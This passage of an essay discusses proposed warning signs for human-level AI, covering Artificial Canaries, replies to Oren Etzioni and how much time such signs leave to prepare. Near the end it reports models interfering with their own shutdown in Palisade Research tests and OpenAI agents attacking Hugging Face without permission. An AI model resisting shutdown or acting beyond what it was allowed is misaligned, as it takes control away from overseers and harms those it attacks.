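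Neither deadline has passed. Marcus forecast early in 2025 that no single system would complete more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Since then, the strongest evidence that a system can do any of them has been Astra's near-perfect score on ARC's unfamiliar games, which is relevant to the video-game task. But those games are far simpler than most commercial ones, so the judges might want more evidence.

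### Signs chosen by experts

Etzioni, Brooks and Marcus chose their warning signs by personal judgment. A year after Etzioni's article, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic approach in *Artificial Canaries*, asking many experts what stands between today's AI and some important event, then working out which of those obstacles matter most.

They tried the method on AI that would match an average adult at the mental abilities that economically important tasks need. Carla Zoe Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what held current methods back. Cremer and Jess Whittlestone turned each obstacle into a milestone and drew arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. For example, they thought a machine must handle abstract concepts before it can reason about things it cannot observe, and must do that before it can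 reason about causes. A milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that blocks the only route to something important, is a canary. *Artificial Canaries* names three candidates:

- **Variable binding** is the ability to keep a rule separate from the particular things it applies to.
- **Flexible memory** is the ability to store knowledge, reuse it, and revise it when new information arrives.
- **Positing unobservables** is the ability to use ideas that are not visible in a scene, such as a number or an intention.

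None of the three has a pass mark, so they can't be judged as strictly as Etzioni's. The evidence is mixed for the first two. GPT-5.2's scores on ARC puzzles dropped when Melanie Mitchell's group swapped the digits for other symbols, which suggests that it had not fully separated the rules from the digits. Astra did much worse on ARC's games without software that preserved its reasoning between moves, so its memory still depends a good deal on external software. The third ability looks closest to being achieved, since Astra worked out rules and goals that nobody had described to it.

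Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves and called it far from definitive. They also warned that publishing a list of the most important missing abilities might show developers what to work on next. But their approach should give earlier warning than Etzioni's. A self-driving car or an AI doctor depends on many abilities at once, so it is likely to appear later than an ability on which many others depend.

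### Whether the signs leave time to prepare

The replies to Etzioni in 2020 mostly accepted his warning signs but disputed his assurance that they would leave ample time to prepare. *Response to Oren Etzioni* agreed that human-level AI would be close once a machine could work as a doctor or frame its own learning problems, so it argued that people should prepare before that happened. It compared his advice to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic breaks out, and it appeared as Covid was spreading. One reader added that researchers need to find out early which kinds of AI are easiest to make safe, while they can still choose between them.

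Another reply, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, argued that developers might build a machine with a doctor's abilities but never release it because they thought it unsafe, so the public would not learn that this warning sign had appeared. It also pointed readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay arguing that AGI has no fire alarm, meaning no event that would make everybody agree it was time to act.

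Etzioni compared the case for preparing at once to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell justifies believing in God. He pointed out that an equally unlikely god might punish belief, so reasoning from infinite harms can justify anything. This is a sound objection to anyone who relies on a minute probability, but it does not apply to most of his critics, who thought the chance was well above the risk of a house fire, against which people routinely insure.

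The years since 2020 give some support to both sides. The fourth canary fell in late 2022, and by most definitions AGI had not arrived four years later, so there was a gap between the warning and AGI. If François Chollet's date of 2030 for AGI is right, the gap will be a little over seven years. Whether that is ample depends on how long researchers need to learn how to control such machines. Suppose, as before, that they need 20 years on average. If they had started when the canary fell, there would be about a 70% chance that they would still not have succeeded by 2030. If they had started with the open letter of 2015, the chance would be 47%.

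Engineers have learned a good deal about off-switches since 2022, but they also do not yet have the robust ones that Etzioni expected them to design in the time available. In 2025 several leading models interfered with their own shutdown in Palisade Research's tests, though clearly instructing them to put shutdown first stopped nearly all of this. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before the company stopped them all.

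Yudkowsky's point about alarms has held up better than Etzioni's promise. When one of Etzioni's proposed warning signs appeared, many people were alarmed, but many others, including Etzioni, were not. He seems never to have announced that the sign had appeared.

At an event in Bellevue, Washington, in early 2026, reported by GeekWire, Etzioni disagreed with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had called AI a new digital species. Etzioni said agents were "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf". His main complaint was that their ability has a "jagged edge". An agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on another that was nearly identical. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said. He has a professional interest in the question, as a co-founder of Vercept, a start-up that makes agents.

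The complaint is consistent with the judgments on whether his canaries had appeared. Driving and medicine require reliability in unusual situations, and machines have only partly managed them, while mistakes matter less in conversation. But an unreliable agent can still do damage, as Etzioni recognised in discussing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted 1.6 million of them in a weekend. He thought it overhyped but called it a "security nightmare", because the agents had access to private information and read messages that nobody controlled. He expected software agents to interact on a large scale in future. Within months, OpenAI's agents were doing so without permission, and those that attacked Hugging Face were not working on anyone's behalf in the sense he meant.
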